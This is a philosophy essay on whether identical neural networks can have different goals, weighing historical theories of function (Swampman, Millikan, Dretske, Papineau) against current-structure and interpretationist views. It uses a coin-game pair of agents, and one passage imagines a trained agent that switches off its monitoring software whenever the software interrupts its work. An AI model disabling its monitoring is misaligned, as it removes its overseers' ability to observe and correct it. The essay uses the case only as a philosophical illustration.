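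Grindrod also doubts that training on human feedback could give a model contentful states, because it would be odd for such a marginal stage to do so when the earlier stage accounts for most of the model's impressive abilities. But a function doesn't depend on how much work went into producing it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and is now a toy. The compound needed little alteration to acquire its new function, and a short second stage of training might likewise give a new function to weights that mostly came from the first.

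Grindrod applies the historical view to words. According to Millikan, speakers keep reproducing a word because it is useful to them and their hearers, and its meaning depends on that lineage. Grindrod argues that a language model's output belongs to the same lineage, since the model learned from a vast record of people using words for their purposes. If so, a model could write a meaningful sentence about Paris without having any thoughts about Paris. By the same reasoning, history could determine what the model's words mean without determining whether the model has goals.

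In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider whether the way a network is scored in training could determine what its outputs mean. They imagine a network called SmartCredit that rates loan applicants. Programmers label past cases as high or low risk, and a scoring function penalises the network when it disagrees with the labels. Its output might mean "high risk" because the training scored it against that property. They offer this as one option among several and don't commit to it.

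Suppose a programmer labels three people high risk who in fact repaid their loans. It is then unclear whether SmartCredit learned to detect people who are high risk, or people who are either high risk or one of those three. Cappelen and Dever describe two theories that disagree if even one label is wrong. According to one, SmartCredit detects the property the labelled cases really share; according to the other, it detects the property the labeller had in mind.

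### The verdict on the coin pair

In the coin pair, network A was rewarded for touching the coin and network B for reaching the last square. Because their rewards had different causes, the historical view seems to give them different goals. On a level where the coin lies halfway along, both would run past it to the end, as Langosco and colleagues' agents generally did. On the historical view, A would then have failed and B succeeded, even though they made exactly the same moves. A would have failed at what its own weights are for, as well as disappointing its programmers.

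During training, A touched the coin by reaching the last square, so reaching the last square helped to cause the reward in both runs. Touching the coin helped to cause the reward only in A's run, and in B's it was a by-product, like the thump of a heart. Both networks therefore have the function of reaching the last square, and A has the further function of touching the coin. On the altered level, A performs the first function but fails at the second, much as a heart might contract on time but move no blood because a valve is stuck.

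In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) objects to theories that allow identical networks to differ because of their training. On one such theory, a language model's words refer to things only after the model has learned from human feedback. If a model were already so good that the feedback changed none of its weights, its words would still begin to refer to things. Søgaard thinks this leads to absurdity because engineers constantly copy models, and some copies would understand language while others would not.

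A historical theorist can answer this case by saying that training which changed nothing selected nothing, and so created no new function. This answer doesn't work for the coin pair, because rewards shaped both networks throughout training. There she has to accept that the identical networks have different goals. That is surprising, but it is also surprising that, of two identical patches of skin, one can be sunburned and the other not. Anyone who raises the objection needs a reason to think that goals aren't like sunburn in this respect.

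### A cause that left no trace

In the update rule, *θ* + reward × (1 − *p*), the reward appears as the number 1, and nothing in the rule depends on where the 1 came from. Once we know that the reward was 1, knowing whether contact or position produced it doesn't help us predict the new weight. It seems strange that this difference could determine what the weights are for if it never affected any of them.

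But natural selection works in the same way. Suppose dark wings save a thousand moths in one forest by hiding them from birds, and a thousand in another by absorbing heat. The genes for dark wings spread equally fast in both forests, but the wings' function is camouflage in one and heating in the other. Historical theories of function have always depended on why a trait helped its bearers survive, which a count of survivors doesn't include. A theorist who ignored every cause missing from the count couldn't explain why the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound.

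The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by size. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy still selects balls for being small, not for being green, even if nobody ever drops in a large green ball to check. Similarly, A could have earned its rewards for contact even though no training level separated contact from position.

So the lack of a trace doesn't refute the verdict, but it does mean that the verdict depends on the rewards having had different causes. That isn't obvious in a video game, where the coin isn't a physical object. Suppose every level is 60 columns wide and the coin is in the last column. The first program might detect contact by checking whether the agent's column matches the coin's, and the second by checking whether it matches the last column. Both checks compare the agent's column with 60, and the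 programs differ only in where they look up that number. Because the number never changes, a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, might replace both lookups with 60. The machine would then run identical programs, and the same events would have caused the rewards in both runs.

In that case, a theorist who relies on causes has to say that A and B have the same goal. A robot version of the experiment would avoid this problem if one reward came from a touch sensor in a real coin and the other from a pressure plate in the floor, because no compiler could merge the two.

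She could instead appeal to what the programmers intended, which Cappelen and Dever list as one possible source of an AI system's purpose. (They also suggest the system's own equivalent of survival, and the purposes of the humans and the system taken together.) But what the programmers intended is not always what caused the agent's rewards. A programmer who wants the agent to get the coin might write the position check as a shortcut, knowing that the coin is always on the last square. The agent's goal is then the coin if the programmer's intention determines it, but the last square if the cause of the rewards does. Appealing to intentions also gives up Papineau and Dretske's aim of explaining purposes without relying on purposes that someone already has.

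### Two goals or one?

Or training may have left both goals indeterminate. Dretske worried about this with certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up to their deaths. Their magnets gave the wrong direction if their function was to indicate where there is little oxygen, but worked perfectly if it was to indicate magnetic north. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating low oxygen by indicating magnetic north, and Dretske concluded that there was no clear case of error.

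A's training has the same structure. By reaching the last square, the agent touched the coin, and this caused the program to issue a 1. If we take the last of these steps as the goal, then A and B have the same goal, which is to make the program issue a 1. The theorist can reply that she doesn't need to choose just one, because a part can have a series of functions. A heart contracts in order to pump blood, and pumps blood in order to deliver oxygen. A and B would then share most of their functions and differ in one.

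A stronger argument for indeterminacy is that selection needs alternatives to choose between. Some hearts thump but move too little blood, and animals with such hearts tend to die, so natural selection has favoured pumping over mere thumping. Training never favoured the coin over the last square in this way, because touching the coin and reaching the last square always happened together. If "selected for the coin" means that training favoured the coin over the last square, then A was not selected for the coin, and likewise B was not selected for the last square. Both networks would have the goal of reaching the place where the coin and the last square coincide, and there would be no fact about whether they fail when the coin is not on the last square.

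A historical theorist can consistently accept either view. If selection for an effect only requires that the effect caused the reward, as in Sober's toy, A and B have different goals. If it requires that training favoured the effect over some alternative, they share one indeterminate goal. The first reading better fits how we normally talk about causes, since we say that a key opens a lock because of its shape even if nobody has ever tried a key of another shape.

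Even on the first reading, a theorist could accept everything about A's history and still deny that its goal is the coin. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which gain a mutation that makes them enjoy the sight of red. These kimu climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that sends them uphill represents a place free of snorf. Pietroski found this hard to believe, since the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepted the result, but on some other historical theories the kimu represent red.

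Network A is much like the kimu. It was rewarded for touching the coin, but it runs past the coin to reach the end of the level. Cappelen and Dever describe a financial adviser whose bank asks him to approve whichever loans will improve its finances. He does well, and the bank asks what he looks for in an application. If he answers "loans that will improve your finances", he is holding something back, because he must be looking for some other property, and the bank's finances are the reason he looks for it. Similarly, one could say that A aims at the end of the level and acquired that aim because the coin was there. B also aims at the end of the level, so the twins would have the same goal, with different explanations of how they acquired it.

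## Do the standard replies to Swampman work for networks?

Both networks in the coin pair went through training, so a historical theorist can look there for their goals. An unselected twin has no past to look to, so the objection from Swampman applies to it too:

1. The unselected twin has goals.
2. The unselected twin has no history of selection.
3. So goals don't require a history of selection.

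The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true because we described the case that way. A historical theorist therefore has to deny the first premise or explain why it doesn't refute her theory.

That premise is weaker for networks. Swampman seems to have desires because he is exactly like Davidson, and nobody doubts that Davidson had desires. But many people doubt that any network has goals, so they will also doubt that the twin does. The objection works only against someone who accepts that trained networks have goals. That person has to explain why the twin, which would do all the same things, has none.

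### Denying that the twin has goals

Dretske denied that Swampman has any thoughts, and tried to make this easier to accept with a story about a car. In Ryder's retelling in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a whirlwind assembles an exact copy of Dretske's Toyota Tercel. The copy, Twin-Tercel, has a fuel gauge, but the gauge doesn't have the function of indicating the fuel level, so it doesn't represent the fuel. If the needle stayed at half while the tank emptied, the gauge in Dretske's own car would be broken, but the one in Twin-Tercel wouldn't be, because it never had a function.

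Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, gives a similar argument using a heart attack. A clot blocks one of Lalor's arteries just as an exact physical double of him appears. On the historical view, nothing is wrong with the double, even though something is wrong with Lalor. Someone with unusual standards could insist that the double's artery is fine and the rest of its heart is at fault, and the double has no past that would prove them wrong. If a belief must be able to be false, and nothing about the double can be right or wrong, then the double has no beliefs.

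It is harder to deny that a person has beliefs. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau reports that a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought of answering that they might be conscious even without beliefs. But most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people seems different because they have plans, relationships and projects, and according to the theory, Swamppeople have none of these. Papineau agreed that eating Swamppeople would be wrong.

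Networks fall somewhere between the car and the person. If a network trained to find tumours in scans and its unselected twin, which has the same weights, both miss the same tumour, it is natural to say that the trained network made a mistake and that the twin is only a file of numbers that had been useful until then. Few people would object to deleting the twin, so denying that it has goals is easier to accept than denying that Swamppeople do.

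But Papineau also discusses a case with a more practical consequence. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagined a brain implant that forms by accident in a laboratory overnight and that a surgeon uses by mistake instead of the designed one. If it restores the patient's beliefs perfectly, the patient has no reason to complain about its history. Suppose that a trained agent switches off its monitoring software whenever the software interrupts its work, and that its unselected twin does the same. Learning that the twin had arisen by chance would give an engineer no reason to leave it running, because she cares about what it will do next, and its origin makes no difference to that.

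Twin-Tercel also proves less than Dretske wanted. The gauge in an ordinary car has the function of indicating fuel because engineers designed it to and drivers rely on it, so we should expect a gauge that no one designed or relies on to lack that function. An agent that steers itself around obstacles may not need people to give it goals, and Twin-Tercel doesn't show that it does.

### Water and real kinds

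Many defenders of the historical view would rather call Swampman irrelevant. Papineau treats the view as a scientific claim, like the claim that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. On this view, we recognise beliefs and desires by what they do, and the states that do these things in the actual world all turn out to be products of selection. Swampman is imaginary, so he can't refute this claim about the actual world, just as nobody thinks the imaginary liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth refutes the claim that water is H<sub>2</sub>O.

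Papineau accepted that real Swamppeople would "present a real threat" to the theory. He thought we could dismiss a few, as we might dismiss rare molecules of heavy water, but that the theory would be false if there were many.

This reply doesn't settle whether Swampman has beliefs. He has none if "belief" always names the kind of state that plays the role of belief in our world, but he has some if it names whatever plays that role in the situation under discussion. In 2001 Papineau thought nothing important depended on this choice, though he later decided that Swampman would represent nothing. The 2001 reply therefore protects the historical theory of human minds but leaves open whether the unselected twin has goals.

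Millikan has a stronger reason to exclude Swampman. She defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and face similar pressures. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same inner structure. We could learn from Swampman that Davidson is tall and speaks French with an accent. But Davidson shares a kind with us through ancestry and with Swampman through structure, so it doesn't follow that Swampman shares a kind with us. Millikan argues that no science of human psychology covers Swampman.

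The philosopher Peter Schulte objected to the comparison with water. Being made of H<sub>2</sub>O explains why water behaves as it does, but a history of selection doesn't explain in the same way how a belief affects behaviour now. The brain's present structure explains that, and Swampman has the same structure.

Papineau replied that the nature of a kind is instead supposed to explain why certain features keep occurring together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop, because natural selection repeatedly shaped animals to catch insects in flight. Similarly, animals that represent their surroundings tend to recognise an object from many angles, build up shapes from edges and adjust their responses by learning. Selection explains why these abilities go together in animals that evolved them separately, so Papineau concludes that selection is part of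 what representation is.

A historical theorist can extend this reply to networks. Landau and Keren describe how a network trained to classify images may develop early layers that detect edges and later layers that respond to parts of objects. If training explains why these features recur in networks built by different people, then trained networks form a kind. The unselected twin doesn't belong to that kind because it has the same features by luck.

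But the twin does belong to a kind based on structure, and this matters much more for networks than for people. Davidson and Swampman are probably the only members of their kind, and they start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. A company can run thousands of copies of a chatbot without any of their weights changing. People already rely on this shared structure when they test one copy to learn about the others, and they would learn just as much about an unselected twin.

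### Swampmen that really exist

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that evolution has produced many real creatures like Swampman. For example, a random mutation might give an animal a new inner state that occurs when a certain danger is near and makes the animal avoid it. The animal lives longer and passes the state on. In its offspring the state has a short history of selection, so on the historical view it represents the danger. In the parent it has no such history and represents nothing, although parent and offspring respond to the danger in the same way. Every new type of representation must have had a first owner, so there have been many such animals.

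Peters admits that the parent isn't physically identical to its offspring and, unlike Swampman, has ancestors. A historical theorist could also accept that the first owner represents nothing, just as the first structure that pumped blood may not yet have been for pumping. But the theorist can no longer dismiss the problem as fictional.

Neural networks can avoid the physical differences. With a learning rate of 1, the earlier one-weight model reaches *w* = 2 in a single update, and further examples on the same line leave it there. A copy saved right after that update is therefore identical to one saved after a million correct answers. The weight in the first copy has never produced a correct answer, like the state in Peters's first animal, while the weight in the second has produced a million.

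The claim that only the second copy has a function conflicts with the historical theorist's reply to Søgaard, that training which changes nothing selects nothing. By that rule, the second copy's million correct answers gave it no function either, because they changed nothing. If she gives up the rule, she has to say that the weight gained a function without changing, and Søgaard's objection applies again.

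She could instead say that the update itself counts as selection. The slope moved the weight to 2 because 2 reduces the error, so training selected that value for its effect. On this view, both copies have the same function. I think this is her best answer, but it makes training look more like design than like natural selection, because it gives a value a function before that value has succeeded at anything.

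Real networks pose little threat to Papineau's reply. A counterexample would have to play the role of a belief or desire and also lack any history of selection. Copied, merged and distilled networks fail the second condition because their weights all derive from training. Untrained networks, which typically have random weights, meet it but produce nothing like purposeful behaviour. Ten coin tosses might reproduce a trained network with ten binary weights, but nobody thinks a network that small has desires. A large network that matched a trained one by chance would meet both conditions, but such a match is so unlikely that the case is as fantastical as Swampman.

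The reply is much weaker against the coin pair, because these two networks could actually exist. A historical theorist who says that they have different goals does have a precedent in biology. As Millikan points out, biologists count sibling species as separate because of their separate ancestry, even though they can be very hard to tell apart. But biologists have reasons to care about ancestry, and the theorist would need to give reasons for caring about it here.

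### Contents assigned by fit

Ryder denies that Swampman's thoughts can be true or false but allows him something similar. The argument begins with an imaginary machine that makes small plastic models. When someone puts a hat into it, the machine makes a mould of the hat, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. The plastic model represents that particular hat because that hat was its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a lump that happens to look like Elvis, the lump doesn't represent Elvis.

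On Ryder's theory, the cortex also builds models, using patterns in the world as templates. Swampman's brain contains the same structures as Davidson's, but they had no templates. Ryder compares them to a rock that happens to have the same shape as Davidson's house. A hiker who found the rock could use it to work out the shape of a part of the house he hasn't seen, but the rock would be accurate only by luck.

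Ryder thinks this lucky fit is enough for "pragmatic" content. If one of Swampman's structures fits Davidson's house best, and Swampman is disposed to use it when dealing with that house, we can treat it as being about the house. We can then say he opened the door because he expected to see his mother. He can also have states that work like beliefs and desires, because on Ryder's account a state's role in the brain makes it a belief or a desire.

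The substitute stops working when the fit is poor. Ryder imagines Swampwoman, who looks like Millikan but whose brain resembles Millikan's only slightly. She gets around badly, and we wouldn't want to say she has hundreds of false beliefs about Millikan's family and cats. Her thoughts aren't about anything in particular. But if someone scrambled Millikan's brain until it matched Swampwoman's, we would be much more willing to say Millikan now had many false beliefs.

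We react to networks in a similar way. An untrained language model will answer a question about the capital of France with random tokens, and nobody says it is mistaken about France. If someone adds noise to a trained model's weights until it answers just as badly, we say the model is broken. This contrast is some of the best intuitive support for the historical view of networks. But "broken" may describe what the model used to be, just as we call a pile of bricks a ruined house without thinking it is still a house.

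When a goal fits a network's behavior well, pragmatic content makes history less important. An unselected twin of network A would, like A, run to the end of the level wherever the coin is, so reaching the end is the goal that best fits both. If A's "real" goal is the coin because of its training, that goal predicts A's behavior less well than the substitute does. Ryder's substitute makes it easier to deny that the twin has goals, but it also leaves less for A's real goal to explain.

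Theories that keep functions but drop history might give the twin a real standard of success. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that these theories have difficulty explaining which conditions are normal without appealing to history. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, for example, a state represents prey only if the system that produces it tends to correct it when there is no prey. A blindfolded animal can't make visual corrections, so its visual states would lose their content. Schroeder could say that the animal would correct them under normal conditions, but then he has to explain what makes open eyes and daylight normal. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible candidates are design and selection, which are both facts about history.

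A's twin always gets the coin on levels where the coin is at the end, but usually doesn't on other levels, so it matters whether levels with the coin at the end are the normal ones. A's training gives us a reason to count them as normal, but the twin had no training. A theorist who wants to give the twin a standard of success must therefore find one in its present structure or choose one.

### Goals that arrive later

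Swampman can gain content over time. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, ties content to what he calls task functions. Roughly, a system has the task function of producing an outcome if it does so reliably in varied conditions, and if evolution, learning from feedback or the system's own survival has stabilised this behaviour. A child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile acquires the function of making the parent smile, whatever happened in human evolution.

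On this view, Swampman has no content when he first appears, because there is no pattern of success and failure for content to explain. He acquires it piece by piece as he learns. Shea accepts the initial lack of content as a drawback, but a smaller one than that of standard historical theories, on which Swampman would lack content even after a long life. According to Lalor, Neander thought Swampman could only "replica-learn".

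Landau and Keren apply Shea's answer to language models, whose internal states can get their functions from learning, design and stabilisation instead of evolution. That works well for a trained model, since training is largely feedback. The answer is harder to apply to an unselected twin, because companies commonly keep a chatbot's weights fixed while people use it. Swampman's brain changes when he learns that he was wrong, but the twin's weights would stay as chance produced them, even after a million conversations.

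But the twin can adapt within a conversation. A chatbot produces each new token based on the earlier text, so a user's correction can affect every later answer. Suppose a user rejects long answers and accepts short ones, and the twin starts to give short answers. This looks like the child learning to clap. To check, we could rerun the conversation and change only the user's reactions. If the answers still became shorter, the feedback didn't cause the change, and the twin may just be continuing a pattern in the text. If the answers no longer became shorter, then on Shea's account we have a reason to say that the twin has acquired the function of giving answers that this user accepts.

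That function would last only as long as the conversation, and the same weights could acquire a different one with another user. A trained network with identical weights would adapt in the same way, so the two networks would share any goals they acquired in matching conversations. They could differ only in goals they had before those conversations.

Survival could give the twin's weights a function. If someone keeps the file because the network's answers are useful, that usefulness explains why the file still exists. The file might start with no functions and gain several within days, without any change to the weights.

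Lalor thinks that Swampman's states can gain content even faster, within a single act. Suppose that Swampman appears while Lalor is waving away a fly, with his own hand already moving. Swampman will continue only if there is a fly near him too. Lalor says that once Swampman is following the fly with his eyes, his state is about it. This requires some contact with a stable environment. If something moved Swampman every instant to another planet with a different fly-like insect, he would have no thoughts about any of them.

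If such brief contact is enough, the first exchange with a user might give the unselected twin its first contents. The historical and current-structure views would then disagree only about whether the twin had any content during its first few seconds. A historical theorist who thinks months of training matter must require more than brief contact, and a twin with frozen weights may never be able to meet that requirement.

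### Taking the history away

Richmond accepts the real-kinds reply but finds another use for Swampman. Richmond agrees that even if scientists could explain Swampman by saying that he has representations, this wouldn't prove that he has them. We can model traffic as a fluid, for example, even though it isn't one. Richmond instead uses Swampman to find out what scientific explanations rely on.

The method resembles an ablation study, in which neuroscientists remove or disable part of a brain and see whether the animal can still perform a task. If it can, that part probably wasn't necessary. Richmond proposes testing explanations in the same way, by removing history. If Davidson went to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and the scientists didn't know which they had, both groups could map the brain, model its memory and predict what its owner would do. If the explanations work equally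 well in both laboratories, they don't depend on a history of selection. And if representation is whatever these explanations require it to be, its definition shouldn't include history.

Richmond applies this only to explanations of how a system does things, since explaining how it came to do them requires history. Ablation studies also have a well-known weakness. After an injury, another part of the brain may take over the missing part's work, so the animal may be doing the task in a new way.

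Researchers can carry out the Swampman experiment with networks. One laboratory could receive A's weights and training records, while a second receives only the weights. The second laboratory wouldn't know where the weights came from, but it could still run the agent, find the units that respond to obstacles and change them to see whether the agent stops jumping. It could also move the coin and discover that the agent runs past it. The records might even mislead the first laboratory. They show that every reward came from touching the coin, so its researchers might expect the agent to stop for a coin halfway along.

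One could object that the second laboratory still relies on history, because its researchers use their knowledge of how people usually make networks to guess what the units do. This is like another brain area taking over. But if the file were really an unselected twin, their assumption about its origin would be false and the same guesses would still succeed, because they depend on how the weights work. Papineau gives the example of a spinning wheel that someone originally designed as a bicycle. Knowing this would help you understand its quirks, but if you already knew all its causal powers, you would learn nothing more about what it can do.

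However, the second laboratory can't tell whether the agent failed when it ran past the coin. A historical theorist will say that this is what we need goals to explain. Richmond challenges her to find an aim of actual science that researchers can't achieve without the history. Engineers want to know whether an agent has gone wrong, but they can find out by comparing what it did with what they wanted, even if the agent itself has no goal. Biologists can't use this method to judge whether a heart is defective, because no engineer wanted anything from it. We therefore need the historical view less for networks than for hearts.

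## Can goals be read from a network's present structure alone?

On the current-structure view, a laboratory that has only a network's weights can discover the network's goals, because the network's past does not help determine them. But supporters disagree about what researchers should look for, and some versions of the view make goals depend partly on the past.

### The best explanation of behaviour

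One answer, called interpretationism, is that a system's goals are whatever goals best explain its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* lists both Daniel Dennett and Davidson himself as defenders of this view. Dennett wrote that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, write that on this view a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't need a separate internal part for each belief.

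Lederman and Mahowald discuss names that language models make up. On Grindrod's account, the words in a model's output get their meaning from a long line of human speakers, but a new name for a new thing has no such line. If the model has intentions, a simple explanation is that the name refers to whatever the model intended.

The method is easy to apply to network A, which was rewarded for touching the coin. The hypotheses "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" make different predictions only when the coin is moved. If researchers move the coin on ten new levels, the first hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the agent will go to the coin on each level, and the second gives 10%, since the agent may bump into it on the way. If the agent gets the coin once and runs past it nine times, this result is about 43 million (9<sup>8</sup>) times as probable on the second hypothesis as on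 the first. Network B would make the same moves, so an interpreter who considers only behaviour has to attribute the same goal to both networks.

But an interpreter could consider more than behaviour. Davidson was an interpretationist and still denied that Swampman has thoughts, because his interpreter works out what people mean partly from what has caused them to speak. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what someone believes and desires, and initially leaves open what this Interpreter knows. Whether two identical networks have different goals then depends on what the Interpreter knows. An Interpreter who has seen the training records might conclude that A wants the coin and B wants the last square, but one who knows only what the networks would do can't tell them apart. Interpretationism is therefore a current-structure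 view only if it limits the interpreter's evidence to the present.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman do limit it in this way. Their version, objective interpretationism, holds that beliefs and desires are as real as tectonic plates. Plates exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them, which it does because they help explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them. A planet that matched the Earth by chance would also have plates, because the same theory would explain its earthquakes. By the same reasoning, an unselected twin would have its counterpart's goals.

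This version doesn't require structured representations inside the system. Goldstein's earlier paper with Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, investigated internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further and argue that methods that look for beliefs and desires inside a language model are too fragile, so behaviour should come first. The dispute matters for two networks that behave alike but work differently, but it doesn't affect an identical pair, since they match in both respects.

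For chatbots, it may also be a mistake to attribute goals to the weights. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model itself. He says they have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real ones. Goldstein and Lederman also assign beliefs and desires to the individual conversation. If this view is right, one set of weights can support thousands of agents with different goals. The question about A and B then becomes whether their agents would have the same goals in matching conversations, as they would if goals depend on behaviour.

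A harder problem is that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only together. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can guess animals' desires well, because most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate. With language models we are unsure of both desires and beliefs, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. Similarly, the coin agent may want to reach the end, or it may want the coin and wrongly believe that the coin is always at the end. Either would explain why it runs past a coin halfway along, but this is a mistake only if it wants the coin.

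### Dust that spells a sum

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* (Demski, 2025) draws a distinction that helps show what the current-structure view implies. A thing is historically optimised if some past process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose, whatever its origin. Swampman is structurally optimised, since anyone who assumed that his eyes were for seeing would correctly expect them to focus. An unselected twin of a chatbot is too, since anyone who assumed that its weights were for predicting text would correctly expect it to do well on a page it had never processed.

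Demski treats the two notions as alternatives and sees advantages in each. If all purposes come from an optimiser, then a hammer gets its purpose from the person who made it, the person gets theirs from evolution, and the theory needs some first source of purpose. Structural optimisation avoids this regress, because purposes can build up gradually from accidents. A commenter on the post distinguishes *original* purposes, which no earlier purpose produced, from *intrinsic* ones, which don't depend on anyone's interpretation. Any goals an unselected twin had would be original, since nobody gave them to it, but that wouldn't settle whether they were also intrinsic.

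The universe contains so much drifting dust and gas, constantly rearranging itself, that somewhere some of it will briefly form the shape "1+1=2". If structure is all that matters, this accidental shape means that one plus one equals two. Demski accepts this drawback of the structural notion.

One could reply that dust isn't structurally optimised, because assuming a purpose gives very bad predictions about dust in general. If each character came at random from a set of 100, only one string of five in 10 billion would read "1+1=2", and "1+1=3" would be just as likely. Demski doubts that this reply works, since we have to be able to judge things one at a time, and the assumption works perfectly for that particular patch of dust. A footnote to the post expresses some uncertainty about this, with good reason, because once we have used all five characters to decide that the dust is doing arithmetic,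 there is nothing left to predict. If the dust spelled out an accurate textbook, however, anyone who had read the first half could correctly predict that the second half would also be true.

James Diacoumis, whose comment had prompted the post, has a better reply. He answers Demski that a sign has content because it stands between something that produces it and something that uses it. A frog's visual system produces a state when a fly goes past, and its motor system uses that state to aim the tongue. Teleosemantics normally adds that selection must have shaped both systems. Diacoumis drops this requirement and keeps the roles. No mechanism produced the dust textbook in response to the facts it describes, and none uses it. If a reader comes along later, the meaning is in the reader. But Swampman has working producers and users of signs just like ours, so his thoughts have content from the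 start.

This carries over to networks fairly well. When a network runs, its early layers produce patterns of activity that depend on the input, and its later layers use those patterns to select an output. The same is true of the unselected twin. But a weight file on a disk does neither, which puts it closer to the dust textbook. On Diacoumis's view, a chatbot that nobody is running may have at most the capacity for goals.

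Diacoumis admits that the view has problems. It comes close to making the content of a thought depend only on what is inside the thinker, which Putnam and Davidson both rejected. It also doesn't settle which use of a sign counts when several mechanisms could use it. Even the frog is a difficult case. Its tongue shoots out at any small dark thing that moves, so its internal state could mean "small dark thing" rather than "fly". A historical theorist can choose "fly" because flies fed the frog's ancestors. If we can't appeal to that history, "small dark thing" looks at least as good, and on that reading a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake.

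Some philosophers don't think roles inside a model can supply meaning at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's words could have literal meaning only if it had certain kinds of intention, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, this wouldn't help historical theorists, because a trained chatbot's words would be as meaningless as those of a twin with the same weights but no training history.

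### A machine and its interpretations

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, turn the current-structure view into mathematics. They begin with a machine that has internal states, receives inputs and produces outputs that depend on its internal state. An interpretation of the machine assigns beliefs to each internal state, in the form of probabilities about some hidden fact, and it assigns the machine a goal, in the form of rewards. Biehl and Virgo allow an interpretation only if it meets two conditions:

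- whenever an input arrives, the machine's new state must stand for exactly the beliefs that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, would give
- the output must always be the action with the best expected reward, given those beliefs.

They call a decision problem with these ingredients a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. They define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of it as solving such a problem.

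A simple counter shows how this works. Suppose a device hears beeps from the left and the right. It stores a whole number *n*, starting at 0, and adds 1 for each beep from the right and subtracts 1 for each beep from the left. It then moves right if *n* is above zero and left otherwise. We can interpret it as looking for cheese, with beeps that come from the cheese's side 80% of the time. Each beep from the right should then multiply the odds that the cheese is on the right by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so that

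probability of cheese on the right = 4<sup>*n*</sup> / (1 + 4<sup>*n*</sup>).

This is 50% when *n* is 0, 80% when *n* is 1 and about 94% when *n* is 2. The device meets both conditions, because its counter changes exactly as these beliefs should and it always moves to the side where cheese is at least as likely. The calculation doesn't depend on how the device was made, so the members of an identical pair must have exactly the same permitted interpretations.

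The definition also permits other interpretations of the device. Suppose that it hates cheese, and that the beeps come from the wrong side 80% of the time. Each beep from the right now divides the odds of cheese on the right by 4, so a device that wanted to avoid cheese would move right after hearing it. The numbers and movements are the same as before, but the goal is the opposite. Even a rock can be interpreted as having a goal, if we describe it as a machine with one state and one output, doing nothing, and assign it a reward for doing nothing. The definition determines which interpretations of a machine are permitted, but not which of them gives the machine's own goal.

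Biehl and Virgo's definition is also too strict for most real systems, because it requires beliefs to follow Bayes' theorem exactly and so excludes approximate reasoning. They chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism, and they expect other assumptions to lead to other notions of agency.

### The mouse on the ice

The rock passes because it always does the best thing by the standard we assigned to it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change them if it learned that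 its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

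0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so it should go right. The experimenters can then change the ice or the cheese:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
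| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese will switch sides when either number changes, and switch back when both do. It has to know about the change, so the experimenters might let it learn from repeated trials under the new conditions.

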